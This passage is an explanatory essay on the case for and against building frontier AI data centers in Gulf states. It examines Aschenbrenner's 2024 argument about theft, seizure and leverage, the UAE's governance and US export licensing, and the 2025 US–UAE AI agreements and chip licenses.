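# Should frontier AI data centers be built in Gulf states? The 2024 national-security argument and the 2025 US–UAE agreements

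## AI chips, data centers and the Gulf before 2025

The most capable AI systems depend on a small number of very large data centers. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the chips in them, and the United States government controls which countries may buy the best ones. From about 2023, American technology companies formed closer ties over AI with the Arab monarchies of the Persian Gulf (Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman), because the companies needed money and energy, which the monarchies had. The UAE, led by its richest emirate, Abu Dhabi, went furthest.

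### Clusters, weights and gigawatts

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models existing at a given time. It consists of a very long list of numbers, called model weights, which determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output. Training sets these weights. Computers run a batch of text through the model, measure how far its predictions miss, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating the process with new batches for weeks or months. Inference is the use of the finished model, with its weights fixed, to serve users or conduct research.

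Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, gives a sense of the scale because Meta published figures that most of its competitors don't disclose. The model has 405 billion weights. Meta reported that training took about 31 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of the time. That is about 3,500 years of work for a single chip, but Meta used more than 16,000 at once. A cluster is a group of chips in one place, linked to work on one task, and a frontier cluster is one large enough to train a frontier model.

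In training, the links between chips matter as much as the number of chips. After each batch, the chips have to pool their corrections before any of them can start on the next, so one slow connection holds up all the rest. Builders therefore pack training chips close together, though Google trained a model across several data centers in 2023, so distance makes training harder but doesn't rule it out. In inference, the chips answering one user's question don't need to exchange anything with the chips answering another's, so a company can spread inference capacity around the world, and users wait a little less when it is near them. Training and inference use largely the same hardware, though, and the owner of a big, well-linked cluster can switch it from one use to the other.

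Either way, a copy of the weights has to sit on machines at the site. At the common size of two bytes per weight, Meta's 405-billion-weight model takes up about 0.8 terabytes, which fits on one commercial drive. *AI Arrives In The Middle East* (Patel, Ontiveros and Kourabi, 2025) puts the weights of an advanced model at a few terabytes, although the chip time, data and salaries behind them can cost billions of dollars. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on suitable chips without repeating the training.

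Builders measure a data center's size in watts rather than chips, because each generation of chip does more work than the last, while the power supply limits what a site can hold whichever chips the owner installs. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, or roughly double that with the rest of the server, the network and the cooling included. One gigawatt (GW), a billion watts, is about the output of a large nuclear reactor and would run something like 700,000 H100s, more than forty times the number Meta used for Llama. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) estimates that a five-gigawatt site could use as much as a quarter of the UAE's current electricity demand, or about a twentieth per gigawatt.

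### Why AI builders looked to the Gulf

Electricity was the Gulf's first attraction. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, write that the grids supplying American data centers were at their physical limits, and that power shortages and slow permits kept Europe from taking the overflow. The Gulf had plenty of cheap energy. Powers (2026), in *Nvidia in the Gulf*, gives a hostile account of the whole relationship but lists much the same attractions: cheap electricity, generating capacity and a lot of money. This agreement is useful because one might discount SemiAnalysis's view, as the firm is enthusiastic about building in the Gulf and sells data to the industry that does the building.

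Gulf governments place much of their oil and gas income in sovereign wealth funds, which invest it abroad. According to Powers, these funds became important to Silicon Valley in the aftermath of the 2008 financial crisis, and by the late 2010s Saudi capital was the largest single source of investment in startups around San Francisco. AI then required more money than even the largest cloud companies wanted to spend from their own cash. Patel and colleagues argue that Gulf investors have a much lower cost of capital than those companies and are more willing to fund speculative projects than the companies' finance chiefs are.

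Powers reports that Gulf funding for US-based AI companies rose fivefold in 2024. Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign fund, took over a large stake in the AI company Anthropic that had belonged to the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Some months later, in October, another Abu Dhabi fund, MGX, was among the main backers of a $6.6 billion funding round for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. So the Gulf states already owned part of the American AI industry before hosting its largest data centers became a pressing question.

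Of the Gulf's attractions, quick permits have the least direct evidence. Patel and colleagues argue for this advantage mainly by contrast with Europe. The Atlantic Council's *The new playbook for AI leadership*, a think-tank assessment of the UAE, makes a similar but not identical claim, crediting the country's rapid progress to state coordination, long-term planning and sovereign capital. Still, it seems fair to infer that permits are quick in Abu Dhabi, where one government provides the land, the power supply and much of the finance, and a project it wants needs approval from few independent offices.

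The rulers also needed an economy that would outlast oil, and the UAE had settled on AI early. It was the first country to create a ministry for AI, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE bets on Artificial Intelligence supremacy to power digital future* (2026), and it adopted a national AI strategy running to 2031. Consultants encouraged the rulers. Powers cites a 2022 McKinsey estimate that AI could add $150 billion a year to the Gulf economies, though the figure warrants some caution because a small circle of consultancies advises all of these governments. He also notes that the earlier investments abroad had brought home little technology. Abu Dhabi had not gained engineers, data centers or models from its shares in Silicon Valley companies.

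In Khaleej Times' *'Build it and they will come'* (2026), Al Kaissi, speaking for the Abu Dhabi AI company G42, says "capacity is strategy" because a country that rents its computing depends on the supplier. He adds that 3.9 billion people live within 3,200 kilometers of the UAE, close enough for fast connections. That is a sales pitch, and it applies much more to inference than to training, for which distance from users hardly matters.

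Powers thinks the Gulf monarchies are also seeking regime security. In his view, they invest in an industry the American state has come to rely on and expect Washington to protect them in return. He infers this from the pattern of the deals and cites no statement from a ruler, but it fits a much older bargain in which the Gulf states sold their oil in dollars and invested the proceeds in New York.

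### Abu Dhabi, Sheikh Tahnoun and MGX

The UAE is a federation of seven emirates, each with a hereditary ruler. The seven rulers form the Federal Supreme Council, the country's highest authority, and choose the president from among themselves. The presidency has always gone to the ruler of Abu Dhabi, which holds nearly all of the country's oil. A 40-member Federal National Council reviews legislation and gives advice. The rulers appoint half of its members, and voters chosen by the rulers elect the other half. The country has no political parties, and the rulers cannot be voted out.

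Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, the ruler of Abu Dhabi, became president of the UAE in 2022. His brother Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed (also spelled Tahnoon) has been national security adviser since 2016 and deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi since March 2023, according to The National's *Profile* (2023), which also names him as chairman of First Abu Dhabi Bank. In March 2023 he also took over the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, a sovereign wealth fund that Middle East Eye's *UAE security chief takes helm of Abu Dhabi's $700bn wealth fund* values in its text at $790 billion. He is also chairman of G42 (Reddy, 2025, *Tahnoon bin Zayed features in TIME100 AI 2025 list*).

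Sheikh Tahnoun's business and government roles openly overlap. Middle East Eye, which is critical of the overlap, treats him as the epitome of the blurred line between business and politics in the Gulf. *Sheikh Tahnoun*, Al Amir's respectful notice in the Dubai daily Gulf News, approves of it and describes his business portfolio as supporting the UAE's national security interests. An American company that signs a contract with G42 is dealing with a firm whose chairman also directs the security policy of the country where the data center stands.

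G42 is a group of companies. One of them, Khazna, builds and runs the data centers, with large campuses in Abu Dhabi and Dubai. Another, Core42, operates the chips and sells cloud computing to government agencies, hospitals, energy companies and others. Patel and colleagues consider G42 by far the dominant company in the UAE's data-center market and Saudi capacity more scattered. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board, after G42 had agreed with the US Commerce Department to reduce its ties to Chinese technology firms.

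Abu Dhabi set up MGX in March 2024, with Mubadala and G42 as founding partners, to invest in AI companies, chips and data centers. Outlook India's *Who Is Sheikh Tahnoon Bin Zayed?* lists MGX among the bodies that Sheikh Tahnoun oversees, along with G42 and the state holding company ADQ. By the end of 2024, he had a role in the country's security policy, its main AI company and MGX, which had just bought a share of OpenAI.

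### How American export licensing reached the UAE

None of these people could fill a large data center with Nvidia's best chips without an export license, which is the US government's permission to ship controlled goods to a given buyer or country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, writes the rules and grants the licenses. It keeps a list of controlled goods, defined by technical performance, and sorts countries into groups. To ship a listed chip to a country in a controlled group, the seller has to apply for a license. BIS reviews the application under a stated policy, which may be to lean towards approval, lean towards denial or decide case by case.

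BIS applies the system to many chips that factories abroad make with American technology, which matters because Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan. A buyer also needs permission to send controlled chips on to a third country or, in some cases, to transfer them to someone else in the same country.

BIS first imposed these controls on advanced AI chips in October 2022, and aimed them at China. According to Fox Business' *Biden administration restricting Nvidia’s sales of AI chips to some countries*, Nvidia disclosed in a quarterly filing in August 2023 that the government had told it to seek licenses for some sales of the H100 and its predecessor, the A100, to certain customers and regions, "including some countries in the Middle East." Nvidia did not name the countries, but said it had been told during the second quarter of its fiscal year, May to July 2023. Powers reports that in June, during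 that same quarter, the White House brokered meetings between Sheikh Tahnoun and senior executives of Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, so the administration was encouraging the partnership while restricting the chips it depended on.

The general rule followed in October. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), in force from 17 November, extended the license requirement from China and Macau to three existing groups of countries, except for members that BIS also lists in either of two groups of favored partners. BIS had put countries in D:1 over national security concerns, in D:4 over the spread of missile technology and in D:5 because they are under an American arms embargo. The UAE is in D:4 and in neither exempt group, according to the law firm Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Strengthens Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Controls*.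 AI chip exports to the UAE therefore required a license because the country was on a missile-technology list. Another law firm, Squire Patton Boggs (2023), counts about 45 destinations under the new requirement, including all six Gulf monarchies. Nvidia told investors that the rule applied to the UAE and Saudi Arabia but exempted Israel, and that it covered the A100, the H100, several weaker chips and any system containing them.

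BIS said it was worried about diversion, in which controlled chips, or their computing power, pass to someone not allowed to have them. It feared that chips sold to these countries would end up in China. It also feared that Chinese companies would set up data centers abroad and train their models there, so it required a license for sales to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the chips were going.

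BIS said it would presume approval for countries outside D:5, including the UAE, unless the buyer or its parent company was based in Macau or a D:5 country such as China, in which case it would presume denial. On paper, G42 could therefore expect approval, but this was not guaranteed, and delivery still depended on a decision in Washington. Fortune (2023) reported that Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors in November 2023 that the company was working with customers in some of the affected countries to get licenses. China and the other affected destinations had accounted for about a quarter of Nvidia's data-center revenue, but Nvidia expected stronger growth elsewhere to more than make up the loss.

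By 2024 the United States could veto any large AI cluster in the UAE, and its stated policy was to do so sparingly. It could attach conditions to a license, and American companies could also run the data centers themselves, with their own staff and security. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, still argued in an essay that June that the largest clusters should stay out of the Gulf. His argument raises the question of whether a data center's location matters if Americans design, supply and operate the machines.

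## The 2024 argument, premise by premise

*Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) devotes little more than one of its 165 pages to where the largest clusters should be built. The passage comes near the end of a chapter about the money, electricity and chips that AI companies would need by 2030. It is polemical, with rhetorical questions where a policy paper would have evidence, but it makes a definite and fairly short argument.

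Aschenbrenner's argument depends on a view of AI that he spends most of the rest of the text explaining. It starts with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people can do. He thought it "strikingly plausible" that models would be able to do an AI researcher's job by 2027. Companies could then run perhaps a hundred million copies of such a model, and he expected those copies to make a decade's progress in AI methods within a year. The result would be superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person. A country that led in superintelligence by a couple of years, or even months, might be able to defeat any rival's military. Readers who expect AI to remain a useful office technology will find the rest of the argument overstated, because office technology would not be worth seizing a data center for.

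Aschenbrenner said much more about the Gulf in *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, a four-and-a-half-hour interview that came out on the same day as the essay. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (not the Patel of SemiAnalysis) pressed him on most of the steps in his argument. *Dwarkesh podcast on SITUATIONAL AWARENESS* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) reposts the 4 June announcement, which lists the dangers of outsourcing clusters to the Middle East as one of six main topics.

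### The premises

Without the invective, the argument has five premises:

1. The clusters that companies were planning in 2024 may be the ones that will train and run AGI.
2. Whoever controls the site of such a cluster has a hold on the AGI.
3. A site in a Gulf autocracy opens the way to three harms. The host could steal the weights and perhaps pass them to China, it could seize the data center and build AGI there itself, or it could gain leverage from the mere threat of either.
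4. These harms are irreversible.
5. The United States can build the capacity itself.

Aschenbrenner concludes that companies should build the clusters in America "(or close democratic allies)".

The first premise is a forecast he gave in the interview. He put a leading cluster of 2024 at about 100 megawatts and projected one gigawatt in 2026, ten in 2028 and a hundred in 2030. His best guess was that AGI would arrive at around ten gigawatts. He argued that companies were choosing sites three to five years ahead while thinking of them as places to run ChatGPT, and might decide where AGI would be located without meaning to. He didn't claim that any particular Gulf project would be decisive, but a fair chance is enough for the argument because the harm he fears is so large.

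Patel said that inference doesn't need one giant site. Aschenbrenner replied that it is hard to tell inference capacity from training capacity. Much of the work in reinforcement learning, for example, looks like inference, because the model makes many attempts at a task and training then strengthens whatever led to the good ones. An owner can also link separate sites later. In the essay he adds that inference clusters need the same security as training clusters, since they too will hold the weights and companies will want to run their automated researchers on them. On this view, a Gulf data center that never trained a frontier model could still be dangerous.

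Aschenbrenner supports the claim that a Gulf site makes theft easier with a footnote about side-channel attacks, in which a thief infers secret data from signals such as a machine's power use or electromagnetic emissions. These attacks are much easier for someone near the machine. He also links to a November 2023 New York Times report about G42 and China, and told Patel that the Gulf states "have weird ties to China".

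The claim fits poorly with another chapter, where Aschenbrenner argues that American AI companies protect their secrets so badly that China could steal them from San Francisco. He reports that Google DeepMind, probably the best protected, rated itself at level zero on a scale where level four gives some chance against the most capable states. If so, a site in Abu Dhabi would have added little to the risk of theft in 2024. It would become the weak point only after the companies fixed their security at home. Aschenbrenner wants them to do so with isolated data centers, guards on the scale of a military base and staff with security clearances, all of which the United States could impose far more easily in Texas than in Abu Dhabi. The worry about theft is therefore reasonable, but it matters most if the companies also adopt a security program like this, which nobody had yet begun.

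Aschenbrenner told Patel that if a quarter of the computing capacity were in Gulf states and they seized it, the ratio would be three to one, which he thought uncomfortably close. Patel asked why the ratio should matter if what counts is having enough automated researchers to set off runaway progress. Aschenbrenner answered that if one side had a hundred million of them, the other would have 33 million, which might be enough to design new biological weapons. But this assumes that the host has a model worth running. Later in the interview, he said that the UAE is not competitive on its own because it has no leading AI company and no easy way to turn money into progress. A government that seized the chips without the weights would have few people who could train a frontier model on them. Seizure is most dangerous when combined with theft of the weights, and Aschenbrenner does describe the two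 together.

Leverage is the vaguest of the harms and may be the most likely, because the host country doesn't have to do anything. A company with a quarter of its capacity in one country will hesitate to offend that country's government, and so will officials in Washington who depend on the company. Aschenbrenner calls this a "seat at the AGI table". The leverage would be hard to detect, since a concession made under unspoken pressure looks much like one made for another reason.

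Aschenbrenner calls the harms irreversible in both the essay and the interview, but he never argues for it. The claim is plainly right for stolen weights, since nobody can recall a copied file, though the copy matters less as newer models overtake it. He himself thought the theft of GPT-4's weights would do little for China. A seized cluster also loses value as chips fail and better ones appear. He has to rely on his timetable to call a seizure irreversible. If a few months decide the contest, a year's use of somebody else's chips does permanent damage.

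The last premise is mainly about electricity. Aschenbrenner calculates that gas from the fields around Pennsylvania could power even a 100-gigawatt cluster, and he blames climate commitments and slow permits for driving companies abroad. Without this premise, the argument would show only that Gulf sites are dangerous, and policymakers would still have to weigh that danger against the disadvantages of building less.

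His list of the dangers of building in the Gulf does not include attack by a third country. He does write elsewhere in the essay that the government will have to protect data centers from sabotage and outright attack, and he told Patel that a country falling behind would have a strong incentive to destroy its rival's data centers.

### The exception for allies

The words in brackets extend the conclusion beyond the United States. Aschenbrenner is not quite consistent on this, because elsewhere he writes as if all the clusters must be in the United States. But he told Patel directly that allied democracies were acceptable. He also wants Britain, Japan, South Korea and the NATO countries to join a coalition that develops AGI together, and it would be odd to share the technology with them but not let them host the clusters.

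Given the exception, the objection must be to the kind of government in the Gulf rather than to building abroad. A data center in Norway or Japan would also be within reach of foreign police, and its host government could in principle do everything that Aschenbrenner fears from Abu Dhabi.

In practice, the allies had little to offer a company that needed to build quickly. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States as of May 2025. Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers together appeared to have less computing power than a single site in Indiana that Amazon and Anthropic use. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no major AI data centers publicly known to be operating. A company that had run short of electricity in the United States and wanted to follow Aschenbrenner's rule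 would have had to persuade an ally to build much faster than any had so far, while the Gulf states were advertising both energy and capital.

### Nuclear weapons kept abroad

Aschenbrenner accepts that most AI chips will be made in Asia, but he objects to putting the AGI data center abroad. He compares making chips abroad to having uranium deposits there, and putting the data center abroad to building and storing nuclear weapons there, which he expects readers to find absurd.

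But the United States has stored nuclear weapons abroad since the 1950s. Independent analysts estimate that about a hundred American bombs are at air bases in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey. During the Cold War, it also kept some in Spain under Franco, South Korea under Park Chung-hee and Taiwan under Chiang Kai-shek, none of which was a democracy. The United States accepted this because it kept custody of the weapons. American troops guard them, and the bombs in Europe have coded locks that make them hard for a thief to set off.

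This history gives some support to the case for Gulf data centers, because it suggests that the United States can keep something extremely dangerous on another country's soil, even an autocracy's, as long as Americans retain custody of it. It is less clear that they could retain the same custody of a data center. The theft of model weights is harder to notice than the theft of a bomb, because a thief can copy the weights and leave the original in place. The nearest equivalent of a bomb's coded lock is encryption built into the chips, and Aschenbrenner warns against relying on it alone because side-channel attacks regularly defeat it. A data center is also harder to withdraw. The United States flew its bombs home from Taiwan in 1974 and South Korea in 1991, but operators who erased the weights and left would have to abandon the buildings and power lines of a gigawatt site.

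Turkey shows how much a host government can disrupt operations even when the United States keeps custody of its weapons. After the attempted coup of July 2016, Turkish authorities cut outside power to Incirlik air base for about a week and arrested its Turkish commander on suspicion of taking part. The American bombs in vaults there stayed under American guard throughout. The base ran on generators, but a large AI cluster that lost its supply for a week would mostly stand idle, because few operators could afford backup power for the whole load for that long.

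The analogy fits building weapons better than storing them. The United States has never built its nuclear weapons in another country, and a training cluster is where a company both makes and keeps its model. Aschenbrenner gave Patel a more modest comparison, likening Gulf clusters to uranium refining facilities. This is closer to the real problem because an enrichment plant can make either reactor fuel or bomb material, and inspectors have to work hard to tell which, much as an outsider struggles to tell inference from training.

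Depending on foreign uranium deposits is also riskier than his analogy implies. Later in the essay, when discussing chip factories in Taiwan, he asks the reader to imagine most of the world's uranium lying in Berlin in 1960. He evidently worries a good deal about depending on foreign supply when an enemy is close enough to take it.

Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, an assessment of the essay's forecasts on his personal site, objects to the whole nuclear comparison. He argues that states could control nuclear weapons because the weapons needed rare materials, whereas anyone who has a model's weights can copy them without limit. This is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner's hope of a worldwide agreement against the spread of superintelligence, but it supports his narrower argument about where to build data centers, because a single theft does more damage when the thief can make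 copies.

### Oil in the 1970s

Aschenbrenner also draws an analogy to energy, writing that America regretted its dependence on Middle Eastern oil in the 1970s and would repeat the mistake by building AI data centers there. In October 1973 Arab producers, including Abu Dhabi, stopped shipping oil to the United States over its support for Israel in that month's war, and by January the world price had roughly quadrupled. The producers withheld oil they already had, so the episode is a good illustration of leverage but not evidence about the other two harms, seizure and theft.

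Dependence ran mostly one way in the 1973 oil embargo, but in AI it runs both ways, because a Gulf data center needs American chips and software and falls behind if deliveries stop. However, a lost cluster would be harder to replace than embargoed oil. Oil is much the same wherever it comes from, so traders could get around the embargo by rerouting it. A cluster can't be rerouted, and replacing a large one takes years.

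The history also fits poorly with the claim of irreversible harm. American net oil imports kept rising, with interruptions, until about 2005. They then fell steeply as shale drilling spread, and by 2020 the country was a net exporter. The United States escaped the dependence, though it took decades. A delay that long makes the harm effectively irreversible only on Aschenbrenner's timetable, in which everything important happens within a few years.

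### Four senses of control

Near the end of the essay, Aschenbrenner insists that America must control "the core AGI infrastructure". He doesn't define control, and the word covers at least four powers over a data center. Different parties can hold these powers at the same time.

The host state controls the territory and the laws that apply there. Its police and soldiers can enter the site, its courts can order staff to hand things over, and its officials can cut off the electricity. It can promise in a treaty to do none of this, and breaking that promise would harm its own interests, but it would still be able to do so.

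Ownership is a separate matter and can be split, with a local company owning the building and an American company owning the chips inside. Normally the owner of the chips decides who may rent them, so ownership matters a great deal for preventing diversion. In an emergency it matters less, because a government willing to send in soldiers can also transfer the title by decree.

Whoever runs a data center day to day has staff on site, holds the administrator passwords, decides which weights go onto the machines and can see who connects to them. This control is the main protection against theft. American operators can refuse to load the most valuable weights, and with some warning they can erase any weights on the machines before a seizure. They will still rely on electricians, cooling engineers and guards, many of whom live under the host country's laws.

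Finally, a data center needs a steady supply of replacement parts and software. Large clusters break down often. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3.1 405B, or about one every three hours, most of them due to hardware. A government that seized such a cluster and could get no spares would lose computing capacity, but slowly, and it could strip some servers to repair others. The threat to cut off supplies should therefore deter a host that cares about the next ten years much more than one that cares about the next six months.

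Whether location matters when Americans design, supply and operate the machines depends on the harm in question. American operation greatly reduces the risk of theft by insiders and gives some warning of cruder attempts. It offers little protection against a sudden seizure beyond the chance to erase the weights, because whichever side has soldiers at the site would control it at first. Which side has more leverage depends on how the host's power over the site compares with America's power over supplies, and on how soon each side needs the computing.

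### How much depends on a view of autocracy

Much of the argument can be tested with evidence. Researchers can find out how much physical access helps a thief, how long a cluster runs without spare parts, how quickly American utilities can add power, and which models companies run at which sites. The forecast about AGI is also empirical, though people will argue over it until the date has passed. The distinction between Abu Dhabi and Norway rests on a judgment about their governments. Aschenbrenner does not separate how likely a Gulf ruler is to steal model weights or seize a data center from how bad it would be if he did.

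He relies mostly on adjectives to address the likelihood, calling the rulers brutal, capricious and unsavory. He makes one stronger point, telling Patel that a Gulf ruler has no board to answer to. Sheikh Tahnoun heads both security policy and G42, so very few people would have to agree before the state moved against a data center, and no independent court or parliament could stop them.

The counterargument is that these rulers are not capricious. The same family has ruled Abu Dhabi for more than two centuries. It has invested a lot of money in American AI companies, and if Powers is right about regime security, it did so partly to keep American protection. It would lose both the investments and the protection if it seized an American data center. This seems a convincing reason to expect good behavior in normal times, but Aschenbrenner worries about the exceptional case in which a ruler may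 decide that AGI is worth more than the alliance. No government, democratic or not, has ever faced that choice, so there is no track record to judge by.

He gives more support for his claim about how bad the result would be. A dictator with superintelligence could use robot police, reliable lie detection and an army that never disobeys to rule without fear of coups or revolts. He fears this because he wants societies to stay able to discover and correct their mistakes, not because he thinks Western values are better. He says he doesn't know which values are right. This part of the case doesn't require predicting what a particular ruler would do. But he wrote it with China in mind, and hosting a quarter of the world's computing capacity would leave a Gulf ruler far from permanent rule over anyone.

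Patel asked why, if the reason for beating China is to keep a top-down government from controlling AI, the American government should be given that control. He was worried about giving any president such power. Aschenbrenner replied that Congress, the courts and the constitution had restrained the government for more than two hundred years, and Patel answered that they had nearly failed several times. They were arguing about whether the state should take over AI development, but Patel's objection also applies to where data centers are built. The American government could seize a cluster in Texas, so building it there instead of in Abu Dhabi is better only to the extent that American institutions restrain what the government does with it.

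### What Aschenbrenner would offer the Gulf

In the interview, Aschenbrenner himself raised the argument that the Gulf states, if refused, would build with China, and he thought it had "some merit". He proposed two tiers of countries: a small group of democracies that develops AGI, and a wider group, dictatorships included, that receives some of the benefits. He compared the wider group to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and get help with civilian nuclear power. He named the UAE as a candidate for this group, where it could use AI products and run last-generation models. He thought the UAE had a place in the AGI race only because American companies had offered it one.

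He was also suspicious of the warning about China because it reminded him of what several people had told him, that OpenAI's leaders once planned to start a bidding war for AGI between the American, Chinese and Russian governments. He said he hadn't seen the memo, so this is hearsay. Even if true, it would be evidence about OpenAI and wouldn't show what the UAE would do if refused.

Aschenbrenner's offer of last-generation models is harder to reconcile with the rest of his case. If nobody can reliably tell training from inference, and an owner can link sites later, then a large data center that runs old models this year can run the newest ones next year. The sensible way to keep the offer would be to limit how much computing the outer countries get, but he gave no limit. His only figure was the quarter of all capacity in his seizure example, which he regarded as far too much.

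As Dubach notes, the project Aschenbrenner warned against went ahead with the approval of the US government, which Aschenbrenner had expected to take charge of AGI. Dubach credits him with foresight for raising the problem before the deals were made. But the fact that the deals went ahead is not evidence that the dangers were real, and the size of those dangers depends heavily on which of the four kinds of control the United States kept.

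## The 2025 agreements and the export licenses that followed

When President Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the American and Emirati governments announced an AI agreement with terms that bear on all four kinds of control. The governments described the agreement in press releases and a fact sheet, but some of its best-known terms, including the number of chips, have been reported only by journalists citing anonymous sources. Over the next fourteen months, the US Commerce Department put part of the agreement into export licenses and then into a regulation.

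### What the two governments announced

The main item was the UAE–US AI Campus, a five-gigawatt group of data centers on ten square miles of Abu Dhabi. Trump and Sheikh Mohamed unveiled the plan on 15 May, along with the start of work on the first gigawatt. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 would build the campus, and several American companies would be partners in operating it. But in the same release, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promised that "American companies will operate the data centers." The difference matters because control of day-to-day operation is the main protection against theft. A partnership could leave G42's employees with access to the machines and the administrator passwords, while under Lutnick's version only the Americans would have them.

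The department also wrote that the campus's computing was for "US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers". Hyperscalers are the companies that run the largest clouds, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. The department did not explain who would approve the other providers, or whether Core42, G42's cloud company, could be one of them. The two governments promised to work on "know your customer" checks, in which a cloud company finds out who is really renting its machines.

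The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the Emirati text, *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025), a day later. Its four short paragraphs describe a one-gigawatt data center that would meet "robust US security standards" and form part of a planned five-gigawatt cluster. The two governments would also make it easier for Emirati funds to invest in the United States and set up a working group within 30 days to carry out the agreement and monitor progress.

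*President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (White House, 2025), a fact sheet, says the UAE also committed to "invest in, build, or finance" US data centers "at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE." Taken literally, this would require the Emiratis to back five gigawatts in the United States if the full Abu Dhabi campus is built. But the fact sheet gives no deadline, and "finance" might cover a modest loan to somebody else's project. It also doesn't explain whether earlier investments count, such as MGX's investment in Stargate, OpenAI's American data-center venture, which MGX joined as a founding investor in January 2025.

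EnterpriseAM, a Middle Eastern business news service, reports that the Emirati company Core42 is expanding a site in New York State from 18 to 60 megawatts and has leased 20 megawatts in Minneapolis. Those 80 megawatts are less than half of what G42 and its partners planned to switch on in Abu Dhabi in 2026. MGX's shares in larger American projects might make up the difference, but no method of counting has been published, so nobody outside the two governments can check.

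The security terms were even vaguer. The White House said that the UAE would further align its national security regulations with American ones and protect American technology against diversion. The most detailed official account comes from the UAE's ambassador in Washington. *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (Al Otaiba, 2025) describes a "Regulated Technology Environment" in which approved Emirati organizations follow physical and cybersecurity rules, submit to regular audits and outside validation, and accept oversight by both governments. It names no auditor, technical standard or penalty. A source told Reuters that a working group would settle the security requirements later (Malay Mail, 2025). If so, the governments announced the campus before they had agreed on how to protect it.

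Reuters reported in September 2026 that the UAE had also agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for American chips (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times). None of the four official statements from May 2025 contains that promise. The reporters may have been thinking of a narrower promise that G42 made to the Commerce Department before Microsoft's investment in 2024.

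### The reported quota of 500,000 chips a year

No official statement from May 2025 specifies the number of chips. Most accounts of the deal repeat a figure from two news agencies, both of which relied on unnamed sources and warned that the terms could change. According to Bloomberg's *U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein, 2025), the UAE would be able to import 500,000 of the most advanced chips a year until 2027. A fifth would go to G42 and the rest to American companies building data centers in the country.

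Reuters reported the same annual figure and split, and said the arrangement might run until 2030. One of its sources said opposition within the US government had grown over the previous day. Reuters also reported a stricter version of the investment pledge, under which G42 would have to build a similar facility in the United States for every one it built in the UAE. The White House's wording a day later was looser, so either the draft changed or the sources had not described it quite accurately.

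The quota fits the size of the campus. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, estimated that five gigawatts would support up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips, according to Combs's *UAE chip deal*. That comes to 2 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server, network and cooling. At that rate, a year's quota of 500,000 chips needs one gigawatt, and five years of deliveries would fill the campus. Deliveries from 2025 through 2027 would use three gigawatts, and deliveries through 2030 would bring in more chips than the campus could power.

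G42's own share of the quota, 100,000 chips a year, would need 200 megawatts, the same as the first stage of Stargate UAE. The people drafting the quota and the people planning the campus may have worked from the same figures, or they may have chosen round numbers independently. The match doesn't show that the final agreement kept the quota.

Hawkins and colleagues put G42's total at the equivalent of 1 to 1.5 million H100s, about four times what it could have bought under a Biden-era rule that the Trump administration was about to scrap. At 100,000 chips a year for three years, G42 would receive 300,000 chips, which could plausibly equal a million or more H100s because the newer chips do several times as much work.

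### Stargate UAE

Stargate UAE is the first gigawatt of the five-gigawatt campus. Its partners, G42, OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank, announced the cluster on 22 May 2025, a week after Trump's visit. G42 would build it, and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. Al Otaiba conflates the cluster with the campus in his statement, listing these companies as the partners in the whole five-gigawatt project.

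OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes a one-gigawatt cluster, with 200 megawatts "expected to go live in 2026", and Emirati investment in the company's American Stargate sites. OpenAI also promises to make ChatGPT available across the UAE. It presents the deal as the first partnership under OpenAI for Countries, its program to help governments acquire their own AI capacity in coordination with the US government.

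The companies' commitments to each other were weaker than the publicity suggested. Cisco joined by signing a memorandum of understanding with the other partners. Such memoranda normally record intentions without binding anyone to spend money. According to the Cisco announcement in IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE*, the memorandum "envisions" a data center with a target capacity of one gigawatt. OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify how much of the cluster OpenAI would rent, for how long or at what price.

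### Licenses for Microsoft, G42 and Humain

The framework did not authorize any shipments, so American sellers still needed licenses from BIS. Federal law keeps individual license applications and decisions confidential unless the government chooses to release them. The public therefore learns about most licenses from the companies that receive them.

Microsoft was the first to get large numbers of chips into the UAE. Its president, Brad Smith, wrote in November 2025 that licenses from the Biden administration had allowed the company to accumulate the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips there. He added that in September 2025 the Trump administration had licensed the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s, in the form of Nvidia's much newer GB300s. Counting in A100s makes the second license look larger than it was, because a GB300-class chip does the work of at least eight A100s by most measures.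 Microsoft probably received permission for no more than about 7,500 of the newer chips, which would draw about 15 megawatts.

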